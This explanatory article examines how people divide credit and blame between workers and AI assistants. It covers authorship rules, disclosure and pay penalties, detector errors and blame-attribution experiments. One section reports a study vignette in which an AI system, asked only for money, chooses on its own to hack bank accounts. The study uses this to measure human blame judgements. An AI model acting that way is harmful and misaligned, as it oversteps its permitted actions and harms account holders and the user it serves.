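# Who gets the credit and who takes the blame for work made with AI: biased attribution and accountability

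## What has to be decided about work made with AI

Joint work is a text, program, image or decision to which both a person and an AI system contributed. It is now common in offices. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a running survey of employees in the United States, 16 per cent used AI at work daily in August 2026, 32 per cent used it at least a few times a week, and 53 per cent at least a few times a year. Daily use was highest in technology (44 per cent), finance (29 per cent) and professional services (24 per cent). Only 26 per cent of employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI, so a good deal of joint work reaches managers who may have no settled way of judging it.

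People judging work made with AI have to decide how good it is, who deserves credit for the good parts, who is to blame for the bad parts, and whether the person who handed it in may call herself its author. Secretaries, research assistants and ghostwriters raised similar difficulties long before AI. The difference now is that the helper can supply ideas as well as labour, and nobody can hold it to account for either.

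### One report and four questions

Suppose a grocery chain hires a consulting firm to cut its delivery costs. An analyst at the firm spends a week on the report with an AI assistant and signs it. The report suggests that two of the chain's depots share their night deliveries, which saves the chain a lot of money. It also gives a storage temperature for a chilled product that is four degrees too high, and the chain follows it and loses a shipment. The analyst's manager has to judge both the idea and the error.

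Suppose the following happened without the manager's knowledge. The analyst asked the assistant for ways to reduce night mileage and got nine suggestions. She rejected eight and spent two days working out whether the ninth would fit the drivers' hours. The temperature was in a table that the assistant drafted. She tidied the table's layout but never checked its figures.

Who contributed what is a question of fact. The assistant came up with a rough version of the idea and made the entire error. The analyst selected and tested the idea, and let the error through. An observer's judgement about who contributed what is an attribution, and it can be wrong like any other belief about the past.

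Credit means praise, reward or recognition for a good result, and knowing who contributed what is not enough to decide who deserves it. Two managers could agree on every detail of that week and still disagree about whether picking the ninth suggestion was the clever part. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, offers one test, which is whether the person's own judgement and reasons shaped the work. On this view, neither the number of steps a person performs by hand nor the final act of choosing decides the question. The analyst does fairly well on this test because she spent two days with the drivers' hours. She would do badly if she had pasted in the first suggestion unread.

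Blame is moral fault for a bad result, and it takes more than having caused the result. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) sets three conditions for responsibility: the person helped to cause the outcome, is a moral agent, and had a relevant duty. It gives the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but isn't held morally responsible, because a child that young cannot yet act on moral principles. The parent may well be responsible, because the parent had a duty to supervise the child. On this account, the assistant is in the child's position and the analyst is in the parent's, since she let the figure through and had a duty to check it. The comparison is a little hard on her, because a parent watches one child and a report may hold several hundred figures, so how much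 checking her duty required is open to argument.

Answerability is the duty and ability to explain, defend and correct a piece of work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper on supervising AI systems, distinguishes it from blame. An answerable person owes reasons, but if those reasons justify the act, or excuse it by conceding the wrong while removing the fault, answerability does not lead to blame in the usual way. Suppose the analyst had checked the temperature against the manufacturer's data sheet, and the sheet was wrong. She would still owe the client an explanation and a corrected report, but nobody could fairly blame her.

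Accountability means having to answer to someone who can impose consequences, as her manager can. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty, and the law has its own rules for who bears it. The consulting firm might owe the client the price of the shipment even if no individual behaved badly. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault when an AI system is involved, likewise treats moral blame and financial responsibility as separate judgements.

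So the analyst can have contributed almost nothing to the error, yet deserve some blame for it, owe a full account of it, and pay none of the cost. Similar splits occur in ordinary work. *Owning what one did not make* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manager who approves an email that a secretary wrote and then answers for sending it. Similarly, an architect directs a design without building any of it, while the carpenter answers for the workmanship but had no part in the concept.

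AI can widen the gaps between who is responsible for a piece of work, who is able to defend it, and who gets credit for it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes a peer reviewer who submits objections that a model wrote and that the reviewer cannot evaluate. The reviewer is formally responsible for the review and has a duty to defend it, but is unable to do so. Ye also describes a journalist who understands and stands behind every line of an article, but loses professional credit once colleagues learn that AI helped.

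### Two accounts of what makes an author

The word "author" tends to hide these differences because it covers several of the questions at once. According to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), the modern role of author identifies where a work came from, allocates credit and blame for it, and provides a basis for rights in it. When one person made the work and stands behind it, nobody needs to ask which of these functions matters most. Joint work requires a choice, and there are two competing accounts.

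On the contribution account, the author is whoever did the intellectual or creative work. The argument is that employers and readers use bylines to learn who is capable of what, so a byline that names someone else misinforms them. Some writers extend this to AI. Moruzzi (2026), in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, cites several who would recognise an AI system as an author when it produces original work with minimal human intervention, and a longer list who would not.

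On the answerability account, the author is the person who can defend the work, correct it and if necessary retract it. The main argument, from Resnik and colleagues, is that someone has to respond when problems emerge after a paper appears. Other scientists may fail to reproduce its data or suspect that somebody fabricated an image, and flawed results may already have influenced public health decisions. A system that bears no moral responsibility cannot answer for the work. Software developers have reached a similar position for practical reasons. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how open-source projects govern AI contributions, quotes CloudNativePG's rule that "The AI generated it" is "never an acceptable answer". The person who submits code must be able to explain it in review and willing to go on maintaining it.

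Moruzzi also has an example that rules out the crudest version of the contribution account, on which any cause of a work would count as its author. For *Red Wall*, the artist Andy Goldsworthy spread wet red clay on a gallery wall and let it dry into a pattern of cracks. A drying lakebed produces much the same pattern, but only the wall has an author. Moruzzi's explanation is that Goldsworthy acted on a plan and can say why he chose that clay, in that form, indoors. A more careful version of the account is consistent with the example, because Goldsworthy's plan was itself a contribution and the lakebed had no plan behind it.

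Journals mostly avoid choosing between contribution and answerability by requiring both. The best-known rule, in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires authors to meet four conditions: contributing substantially to the design of the work or to its data; drafting it or reviewing it critically; approving the final version; and agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of it. The first two concern contribution and the last two answerability. Chatbots cannot be authors under this rule because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. ICMJE (2026) kept this approach when it expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026.

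Even among humans, expecting each author to answer for everything is often unrealistic in large collaborations, according to *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, because no one has the expertise to vouch for every part. The paper's alternative is that each author answers for their own part and at least some authors make sure that questions about any part are properly investigated. This works for a team of forty people, but it gives the analyst little relief, because if she does not answer for the assistant's part, no one does.

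The two accounts of authorship conflicted in a public case in November 2026. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast method for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had wanted a method of this kind for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with minimal human intellectual intervention. The three then verified the argument carefully, and simplified and clarified it. The byline omits the most important contributor if authorship means contribution, but it is correct if authorship means answerability, because the three people it lists checked the proof and can defend it.

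Many cases fall between this and ordinary assistance. In *Constructive Arboricity in Almost-Linear Time for Dense Graphs* (2026), another paper on algorithms for networks, the researchers name the sections whose ideas and proofs they developed in discussion with AI models, and "take full responsibility" for all of it. That statement covers both credit and responsibility, as long as the human share is large enough to count as a contribution.

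When the human share shrinks further, a rule that requires authors to both contribute and take responsibility can leave a work with no author at all, because the human has contributed too little and the AI system cannot take responsibility. Resnik and colleagues discuss this "no eligible authors" problem as an objection to their own view. They reply that humans should take a larger part from the beginning or, failing that, add something of value afterwards, such as an audit of the data or a repeat of the experiment. This is a reasonable policy for future research, but it is less convincing for a finished proof that is correct and needs nothing more, where the extra human work would exist mainly to justify the byline. In *Generative AI in Publishing*, Yan, Glickman and colleagues (2026) report on an August 2026 panel of statistics and medical journal editors, who agreed that authors must understand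 the work, verify it and answer for it. An audience member asked who should get the credit when a powerful system does correct and creative research but cannot be a co-author, and the panel left the question open.

The analyst's manager faces a small version of the same choice. On the contribution account, the analyst is the author of most of the report, with a reduced share in the idea and hardly any in the temperature table. On the answerability account, she is the author of all of it. A manager who applies the first account to the idea and the second to the error will give her partial credit and full blame. Writers on the subject call this pattern, in which a person who uses AI keeps the blame for bad results but loses credit for good ones, the credit-blame asymmetry. Mixing the accounts may be justified, since credit and answerability may rest on different grounds, but it is unfair if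 the manager does it without noticing or only to some employees.

### Where bias enters

One source of unfairness between employees is the judgement of people who know, or believe, that AI was used. They may mark down the same work by different amounts depending on who wrote it, or penalise the one person who admitted using AI. Ye draws on interviews from Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI for drafting and translation but avoided telling colleagues, who might have taken it for laziness or weak editorial rigour. A journalist in such a newsroom who discloses AI use competes for credit with colleagues who also use it but don't say so.

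The other source is guesswork. If the analyst says nothing about the assistant, her manager may guess from the style of the prose or run the report through a detector, which is software that estimates whether a text was generated by AI. Both kinds of guess are sometimes wrong, and they may be wrong more often for some groups of writers than for others. If a detector wrongly flags 2 in every 100 honest reports by one group and 10 in every 100 by another, members of the second group run five times the risk of a false accusation, even if nobody in the office is prejudiced.

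Solving one problem may do nothing for the other. Taking names off reports stops a manager from treating men and women differently, but it doesn't change the detector's errors, because the detector uses only the text. The problems also add up. When the detector wrongly flags a report, the manager believes the flag and applies any penalty for AI use to someone who didn't use it.

Even a manager who correctly guesses that AI took part does not know what role it played or, as Ye stresses, whether the person understood and endorsed the judgements in the work. In the analyst's case, a correct flag would apply equally to the idea she tested for two days and the table she never checked.

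### How researchers measure these biases

Researchers usually study uneven judgement with vignette experiments, in which participants judge described cases that differ in one randomly assigned detail. For example, 200 managers read the analyst's report, and a random half also see a line stating that she used an AI assistant. Because the line is assigned at random, it must be the cause of any gap between the two groups' average ratings that is too large to be luck. The method's weakness is that participants judge a stranger on paper and have nothing at stake.

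Researchers often express such a gap as an effect size, d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average). If managers who did not see the line rate the analyst's ability at 5.0 out of 7, those who saw it rate her at 4.6, and the standard deviation is 0.8, then d is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69 per cent of the managers who did not see the line gave a rating above the average of those who did. At a d of 0.2, this falls to about 58 per cent, and with no difference it would be 50 per cent. An effect that looks small in a single review can still matter to someone whose work is judged every month.

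Two rates measure a detector's accuracy. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as AI-generated, so a detector that flags 4 of 200 reports people wrote unaided has a false positive rate of 2 per cent. The detection rate is the share of AI-generated texts that it correctly labels, so a detector that flags 170 of 200 such reports has a detection rate of 85 per cent and misses the other 15 per cent. The chance that a flagged report came from an AI system also depends on what share of the reports checked were AI-generated. Both rates assume that every text is either human-written or AI-generated. The analyst's report is a mixture, so someone has to decide how much help from an assistant makes a text AI-generated before anyone can say whether flagging it is an error.

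## Dividing credit between a person and an AI system

Suppose the analyst tells her manager that the assistant contributed to the idea of sharing night deliveries. The manager then has to decide how much of the praise the analyst still deserves. In experiments, people who face this kind of question give more credit for ideas than for tidying up, and more for a whole draft than for a few sentences. But they also change their answer when the contribution stays the same and only the contributor's label changes.

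### The same help from an AI system and from a colleague

He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, surveyed 155 knowledge workers at IBM. Participants were randomly assigned to imagine writing a text at work with either an "AI system" (77 people) or a human colleague (78 people). For each of 18 situations, such as the partner fixing the spelling or writing most of the text, they chose one of seven authorship arrangements, ranging from "you are the sole author" through equal authorship to the partner as sole author. The researchers converted the answers into scores from −3 to +3, where 0 means equal authorship and a higher score means more credit for the partner.

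Across both kinds of partner, help with content (such as new ideas) averaged −1.03 and help with form (spelling, structure, tone) averaged −1.94, which on this scale is roughly the difference between a secondary author and a name in the acknowledgements. Credit also rose steadily with the amount of text the partner wrote. Credit followed contribution in these respects, but the two columns below show where it did not.

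| What the partner did | Average score, AI partner | Average score, human colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Elaborated on existing ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Wrote most of the text | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| Wrote all of the text | 2.05 | 2.70 |

The AI partner gets less credit than a colleague in every row, although the gap for new ideas is small enough that it may be chance. Adding 3 to each score and dividing by 6 converts the scores into shares of credit. This is crude, because nobody knows whether the steps between authorship labels are equally large. A colleague who writes half the text gets about 47%, and an AI system gets about 39%. When the partner writes everything, the participant, who only made the request, gets 5% if the partner was a colleague and 16% if it was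 an AI system.

Part of that difference may be reasonable. Someone has to work out what to ask an AI system for, and several participants counted this as their own contribution. Participants also gave the AI partner more credit for a complete text it produced unasked (2.48) than for one they had requested (1.85), while a colleague's credit did not reliably depend on who took the initiative. Other reasons are harder to defend as measures of contribution. One participant pointed out that a person has to submit the text for publication, and that this "would imply some responsibility, and thus, some credit". Under the answerability account of authorship, that may be a good reason to put the person's name on the text, but it does not show who wrote it.

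In the analyst's case, how much credit the assistant gets depends on how the manager describes its contribution. She asked it for suggestions, and it supplied an idea she didn't have, so two descriptions are accurate. If the manager sees it as an AI system that made recommendations when asked, the average score in the survey is −1.64, which corresponds to an acknowledgement. If the manager sees it as an AI system that added new ideas, the average is −1.03, which corresponds to secondary authorship.

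The participants were all employees of one technology company, and nearly a third of them developed, designed or studied generative AI as part of their job. More importantly, they were dividing credit for work they imagined as their own, and they kept slightly more than half of it even when a human colleague wrote half the text. A manager dividing credit for other people's work is in a different position.

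### Observers judging someone else's work

In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), 407 people each wrote a short essay or story. Some worked alone, some wrote a draft and had ChatGPT polish it, and some let ChatGPT write the draft and then directed the revisions. Then 786 other people rated the results, and about half of them, chosen at random, were told how the writer had used ChatGPT. Both groups rated articles from the same pool.

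At the end, the raters said how far they agreed with four statements about the writers: that they were responsible for the articles, created them, deserved credit for them, and had produced them by their own efforts. Raters who knew that ChatGPT had written the drafts rated the writers' authorship lower than any other group did. Raters who knew that the writers had editing help also rated their authorship lower than raters who knew that the writers had worked alone (p = 0.016, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time). This is an early result, from the time of GPT-3.5. Because the four statements mix credit with responsibility, it doesn't show whether the writers lost credit but kept the responsibility, as the credit-blame asymmetry predicts, or lost some of both.

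The same information lowered the ratings of the articles themselves and greatly changed which essays ranked highest. ChatGPT had drafted 63.6 per cent of the highest-rated tenth of essays when raters did not know how the writers had worked, and 24.5 per cent when they did. The share that people wrote alone rose from 12.1 to 30.1 per cent. A company that gives bonuses only to its top tenth would therefore reward quite different people for the same essays, depending on whether raters had this information. The stories' ratings also fell, but their ranking hardly changed.

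Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. They varied whether a piece of writing came with a statement that AI had produced it. The statement lowered ratings of identical content by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross.

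In most of the 16 experiments, the researchers tried to eliminate the drop. They switched stories between first and third person, gave the AI system a name and a personality, had people read about its impressive abilities beforehand, and described the piece as a collaboration between a person and an AI system. None of these changes worked reliably. In one experiment, which used prize-winning short stories by human writers, the drop was almost exactly the same whether the label named AI alone or a person who had used AI.

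The researchers attribute the penalty to readers finding such writing less authentic. This makes more sense for a poem than for a delivery plan, since people don't usually read logistics reports to feel close to the author. The experiments also ended in mid-2024, and the researchers leave open whether the penalty will persist, shrink or reverse as AI writing becomes more common. At least one recent result points in the other direction. According to a summary in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026), *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar and colleagues, 2026) asked machine learning experts to rate three versions of a paper's abstract: one written by people, one written by a language model, and one edited by a model. Experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than experts who had to guess, and they chose the edited version most often.

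### Lower pay for workers who use AI

Pay is a tougher measure of credit than ratings, which have no consequences for the rater, and the evidence on pay is more consistent. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 participants in total decided how much to pay workers, some of whom had used AI. Participants consistently paid the AI users less. This held across different tasks, kinds of employment, and forms and timings of payment. It also held when real gig workers received real money, so the effect is not limited to hypothetical decisions.

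Kim and colleagues attribute the pay penalty for using AI to participants' beliefs that AI users put in less effort and had less agency. The researchers define agency as being the source of the core intellectual or creative contribution. Workers who kept creative control over the core of the task recovered most of the lost pay. So the penalty depends on what the worker did, at least when the people paying can see it.

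Agency in this sense depends on where an idea started, which makes it a strict test for the analyst. The assistant came up with the idea, although it was only one item in a list until she spent two days testing it. She does well on Cao's test of whether her own judgement shaped the result. A manager who thinks mainly about where the idea started will give her much less credit. Most managers probably won't notice which of the two tests they are using.

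The penalty also shrank when the employment contract made it impermissible to reduce the worker's pay. Such a contract presumably doesn't change people's view of what the worker deserves, but it stops them from acting on it. In practice, the penalty will fall hardest on freelancers and on the discretionary part of a salary. The consulting firm cannot cut the analyst's monthly pay because of one report, but it can give her a smaller bonus.

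### Disclosure to an AI reviewer

The observer is increasingly an AI system. Some academic conferences now use language models to help review papers, and many require authors to state how they used AI, so a model may read that statement before scoring the paper. Leysen and colleagues took 150 real submissions to ICLR 2027, a large machine learning conference, and replaced only the section on AI use. The new sections described no AI use, help with writing, code and research, an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments, or a paper written entirely by AI. Six AI models then filled in the review form, producing 23,652 reviews.

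When a paper disclosed AI help with writing, code or research, no model's ratings differed significantly from its ratings of the same paper with a "no AI" statement. The differences ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. There could still be an effect, but it would have to be small. The human raters in the 2024 study were less favorable to writers who had only used ChatGPT for editing, although that study measured the writer's authorship rather than the paper's quality.

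The statement about an AI agent significantly lowered the ratings that three of the six models gave. The statement about an AI author lowered the ratings from all six, by 0.22 to 4.12 points depending on the model and on whether it wrote a full review first. Small differences can matter because a conference accepts only its best-ranked papers. In a simulated conference with a single AI reviewer, one accepted paper at a time disclosed the agent. Where the penalty was significant, the reviewer rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of these papers than it would have on a second reading without the disclosure.

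The AI-author statement was also the only statement of AI use that did not end with the authors taking responsibility for the content. So the lower ratings may reflect the absence of human ideas, the absence of anyone who answers for the paper, or both, and the design cannot separate the two explanations. The wording may also have affected the ratings, because the researchers wrote only one statement for each level of AI use.

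Leysen and colleagues argue that none of this should affect a rating. A reviewer would not mark a paper down because a master's student collected the data instead of the professor, and should treat an AI system's share the same way, by checking the data, code and analysis. In answer to the objection that experiments run by an AI agent may deserve extra doubt, they say that doubt is a reason to examine the work more closely, whereas these models lowered the score without doing so. Their argument seems right for judging a paper's quality, but it doesn't carry over to credit for people. A promotion committee assessing what a professor can do has good reason to care whether a student did the work.

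### Credit that nobody receives

When observers take credit from a person who used AI, one might assume that the AI system gets it. Whether it does depends partly on how one asks. Suppose the manager has to split 100 points for the depot idea between the analyst and the assistant, and thinks that 60 is about right for her. The assistant then has 40, whatever the manager thinks about praising software, because the points have to go somewhere. Now suppose that the manager rates each contributor separately from 0 to 100. The manager would have given her 90 if she had worked alone. Invented but plausible ratings might look like this:

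| Situation | Analyst | Helper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 90 | none | 90 |
| Helped by a colleague, separate ratings | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Helped by the assistant, separate ratings | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Helped by the assistant, shares must add to 100 | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The analyst has 60 points in each of the last three rows, but her loss means something different in each. When a colleague helps her, the 30 points she loses go to that colleague. When she uses the assistant and the two are rated separately, 20 of the 30 points she loses go to nobody. The forced split hides this and makes the assistant appear to receive a generous share of the credit.

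The survey of IBM employees made participants split credit between themselves and an AI partner. Giving less to the AI meant giving more to themselves, so the survey could not have shown any credit disappearing. The experiments by Li and by Kim and their colleagues measured only the credit given to the human. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it seem likely that the person gets less credit than she would have got alone, and that the AI system gets less than a colleague would have got for the same help, as in the third row of the table. But this is an inference from different people answering different questions. A direct test would need observers to rate both contributors separately for the same piece of work, with an unaided worker and a human helper as comparisons.

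It is easier to see credit disappear when money is involved. When an employer pays an AI user less, the employer keeps the difference and the AI receives nothing. One participant in the IBM survey, who saw no need to credit AI at all, said that "the point of attribution is to determine who gets paid".

In conversation, though, the AI system often does get the praise. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* (2026) retells several cases from a Business Insider report. A worker called Aubrey spent more than a year speeding up a medical manufacturing process. At the presentation to senior leaders, her manager said she had built the whole thing in a minute with AI, and her annual review a few weeks later was lukewarm. Deepak, a developer in India, openly credited the coding tools he used, and believes this stalled a promotion because his managers came to attribute all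 his good work to the tools. These are the workers' own accounts, and an employer might tell them differently. In these accounts, the software got the recognition, but a good review or a promotion has no meaning for software, so no one got the reward that normally comes with recognition, and the company that sells the tool came closest to benefiting.

This is not necessarily an injustice, because credit is not a fixed quantity that must all be assigned. If the analyst had found the depot idea on a competitor's website, people would praise her less than if she had worked it out herself, and nobody would ask where the rest of the praise went. Perhaps an idea that took less human work deserves less credit in total.

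### Whether less effort justifies less credit

The best defence of paying people less for work made with AI is that earnings should match effort, and some of the evidence supports it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the writers who let ChatGPT produce the draft spent significantly less time than the others, so raters who assumed they had made less effort were right on average. People also seem to hold the principle sincerely. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), some participants gave up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of other people who had used a language model for a task, which someone who only wanted to save money would not have done. The paper attributes this to a feeling that it is fair for earnings to match effort.

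People who use AI do not get less credit simply because their work is worse. Li and colleagues, Raj and colleagues, and Leysen and colleagues all compared judgements of the same texts, so quality could not differ. The pay cut that Kim and colleagues found appeared whatever participants thought of the work's quality. The IBM survey compared equivalent contributions but did not specify their quality.

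Two equally good reports can take a week and an afternoon to write, so comparing work of equal quality doesn't settle whether less effort deserves less credit. That depends on what the observer is judging. If they are judging how good a story is, the writer's effort is irrelevant, and lowering the rating because of it is a mistake. If a firm pays an analyst by the hour and an AI assistant saves her ten hours, paying her for ten fewer hours is fair, as it would be if a better spreadsheet had saved them. Bonuses and promotions fall between these cases, because some firms use them to reward hard work, others to reward results or ability, and few say which.

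The argument also holds only if the observer judges the effort correctly. Kim and colleagues traced the cut to *perceived* effort, which can differ greatly from actual effort. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, told The Next Web's source that if a worker mentions AI without details, "the manager's default assumption" seems to be that it reduced the worker's agency. The analyst's manager may picture her pasting in an answer when she spent two days checking it against the drivers' hours. A smaller bonus that might be fair for pasted work could then be unfair to her.

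In a field experiment, the economist David Almog hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images into categories with the help of AI recommendations. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes in detail a part of the experiment in which returning workers ranked 20 real profiles of others who had done the job. Each profile showed how accurate the person had been and how often they had relied on the AI. The evaluators earned more if their scores matched how many answers these people got right in a second job, so they had no reason to reward hard work for its own sake. They still marked down the people who relied more on AI. This could be sensible if, among people with the same displayed accuracy, those who relied more on AI did worse later. The result is striking because the evaluators had just done the same job under the same scrutiny themselves.

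Workers expect to get less credit for work made with AI, and they adjust. In the main experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026), a contract extension depended on an evaluator's feedback. Workers followed the AI's recommendations less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on them, and their performance fell as a result. The engineering executive Thomas Prommer describes a similar response at Adidas (The Next Web also retells his account). When the company made attribution to AI mandatory, his engineers stopped using it because they did not want a chatbot's name on their best work. He says crediting the result instead of the tool worked better. An employer that pays less for work made with AI may therefore get more human effort but worse work.

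## Dividing blame when joint work goes wrong

According to the credit-blame asymmetry, AI help can reduce the analyst's bonus for the depot idea without softening her reprimand for the storage temperature she never checked, even though it might seem fair for it to do both.

### Different requirements for credit and blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argued that credit is harder to earn than blame. People deserve credit for a good result only if they put in effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice, but they can deserve blame for a bad one just by being reckless or negligent, even if they intended no harm. A chatbot can take over much of the effort and skill but not the duty to be careful, so its user has a weaker claim to credit and is as open to blame as before. The researchers worried that this would produce "achievement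 gaps", where no worker can claim a useful result as an achievement, while the same workers still answer for whatever goes wrong.

Under this argument about what people deserve, AI users can earn credit by working hard on the output and avoid blame by checking it properly. The analyst worked hard on the depot idea but did not check the temperatures, so by this argument she deserves a good part of both the credit and the blame.

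Observers may not judge this way. A proper test has to compare judgments of the same person working with and without AI, after a good result and after a bad one.

### Blame for a careless blog post

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, ran such a test on 1,802 people (448 in the United Kingdom, 463 in the United States, 603 in China and 288 in Singapore). They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Participants read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Robin either writes the post by hand with information from the internet, generates it with an ordinary chatbot, or generates it with a personalised chatbot further trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post turns out to be either useful to many people or full of harmful disinformation.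 Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 (none) to 100 (all of it).

The table shows how many points Robin gained or lost by using a chatbot instead of writing by hand. Singapore is missing because the researchers discarded the answers from its no-AI groups, who were shown information about chatbots before giving their ratings because of a programming error.

| Country | Credit, ordinary chatbot | Credit, personalised chatbot | Blame, ordinary chatbot | Blame, personalised chatbot |
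|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Only five of these differences are too large to put down to chance: the three losses of credit for using an ordinary chatbot, and the two British increases in blame. So American and Chinese participants responded roughly as the theory predicted. British participants were harsher than it predicted, and blamed Robin more for using either kind of chatbot. Earp and colleagues had not expected this and could not explain it from their data.

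Personalisation restored most of the lost credit. Participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore gave Robin 14 to 18 more points of credit for a useful post written with the personalised chatbot than for the same post written with an ordinary one. In China the gain was only 5 points, which may be due to chance. Personalisation did not reduce the blame in any country. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Chinese participants gave Robin about 5 points more blame for harm done with the personalised chatbot, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for people's experience with chatbots and their attitudes to technology.

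The evidence that blame stays the same is weaker than the evidence that credit falls. Each group had only about 75 to 100 people, so the 5-point rise in the United States could be real even if the experiment was too small to confirm it. Robin also skims the post in every version, so the results don't show how people would judge someone who checked thoroughly and still missed an error.

### Sharing blame with an AI teammate

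In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied how people divide responsibility between an employee and a teammate, using four studies with 1,801 participants. In each study, a team of two at a bank processes loan applications, and an investigation finds the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they can repay. The story doesn't say which member caused it. Some participants read that the employee's teammate was a colleague and others that it was an AI system. They then divided responsibility with a slider from 0 to 100, so every point one member lost went to the other.

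The human's share of the blame was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI teammate than with a human one in every comparison. An employee called Jo, for example, got 64 points of blame when working with an AI system and 55 when working with a colleague. The seriousness of the mistake made little difference to this gap. It was 11 points for a filing error that forced another team to work overtime, and 13 or 14 for falsified client finances (the paper gives two slightly different averages).

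Participants did the same when they imagined being the employee. With a colleague, they gave themselves 41 to 48 points of blame, a little under half, as one would expect from people protecting themselves. With an AI system, they gave themselves 48 to 59, even though nothing in the story suggested that they in particular had done anything wrong.

Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by autonomy, or how free someone is to choose what to do. People see an AI system as working within instructions and limits that others set, so they look to the human who could have questioned or overridden it. In the study that measured autonomy, participants saw the human as the freer team member, by a much wider margin when the teammate was an AI system. This statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point rise in the human's responsibility. Two other explanations lacked support. Working with AI did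 not make participants feel that their own worth was under threat, and how much of a mind they saw in the AI system did not predict how they divided responsibility.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift. The researchers measured perceived autonomy but did not vary it. They asked about it right after the question on responsibility, with a similar slider, so participants may have kept their answers consistent. All four studies also concern bank loans, the researchers did not preregister them, and nobody in them faced a real reprimand.

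The survey of IBM employees found that people give an AI partner less credit than a colleague for the same help, and Nyilasy's participants also gave it less blame. So a person who works with AI seems to keep more of the credit and the blame than a person who works with a colleague. The credit-blame asymmetry appears only in comparison with someone who worked alone, as in Robin's case.

### Who chose the harmful step

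In the bank's case nobody knew who had made the mistake, but Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants exactly what each party had done. In their story, an AI system makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame both. The researchers varied who chose the crime, and in another experiment they swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instructions and a person did the hacking.

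| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The human ordered the hacking and the AI system did it | 87 | 47 |
| The human asked for money and the AI system chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI system ordered the hacking and the human did it | 87 | 57 |
| The AI system asked for money and the human chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

In three of the four versions, whoever chose the crime got more of the blame. The exception was the human who hacked on an AI system's orders and got 87 points to the system's 57. Participants blamed a human more than an AI system in the same position. A human who chose to hack got 94 points and an AI system 74, while a human who obeyed an order to hack got 87 and an AI system only 47. Carro and Lagnado's explanation, which is close to that of Nyilasy and colleagues, is that a person can refuse such an order, but people doubt that an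 AI system can. Participants still gave 50 points to the user who had only asked for money, which is a lot for a crime that somebody else chose.

The blame people assigned to the user also depended partly on how many other parties were in the story, even though each party was rated on a separate scale. When the researchers added the company that developed the AI system, ratings of the user fell and ratings of the AI system hardly changed. When they split the system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user's behaviour was the same.

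Deliberate theft is very different from a wrong number in a table, so these figures won't apply directly to the analyst. The contrast between the first two rows probably will, because it depends on who made the harmful decision.

### More praise than blame for the assistant

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) examined an AI driving assistant that only gave warnings and so had almost no independence. It described a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching that had priority. The assistant could warn the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. In some versions the assistant was switched off, and in some the cars crashed. The 746 participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100, and mostly regarded the assistant as a tool.

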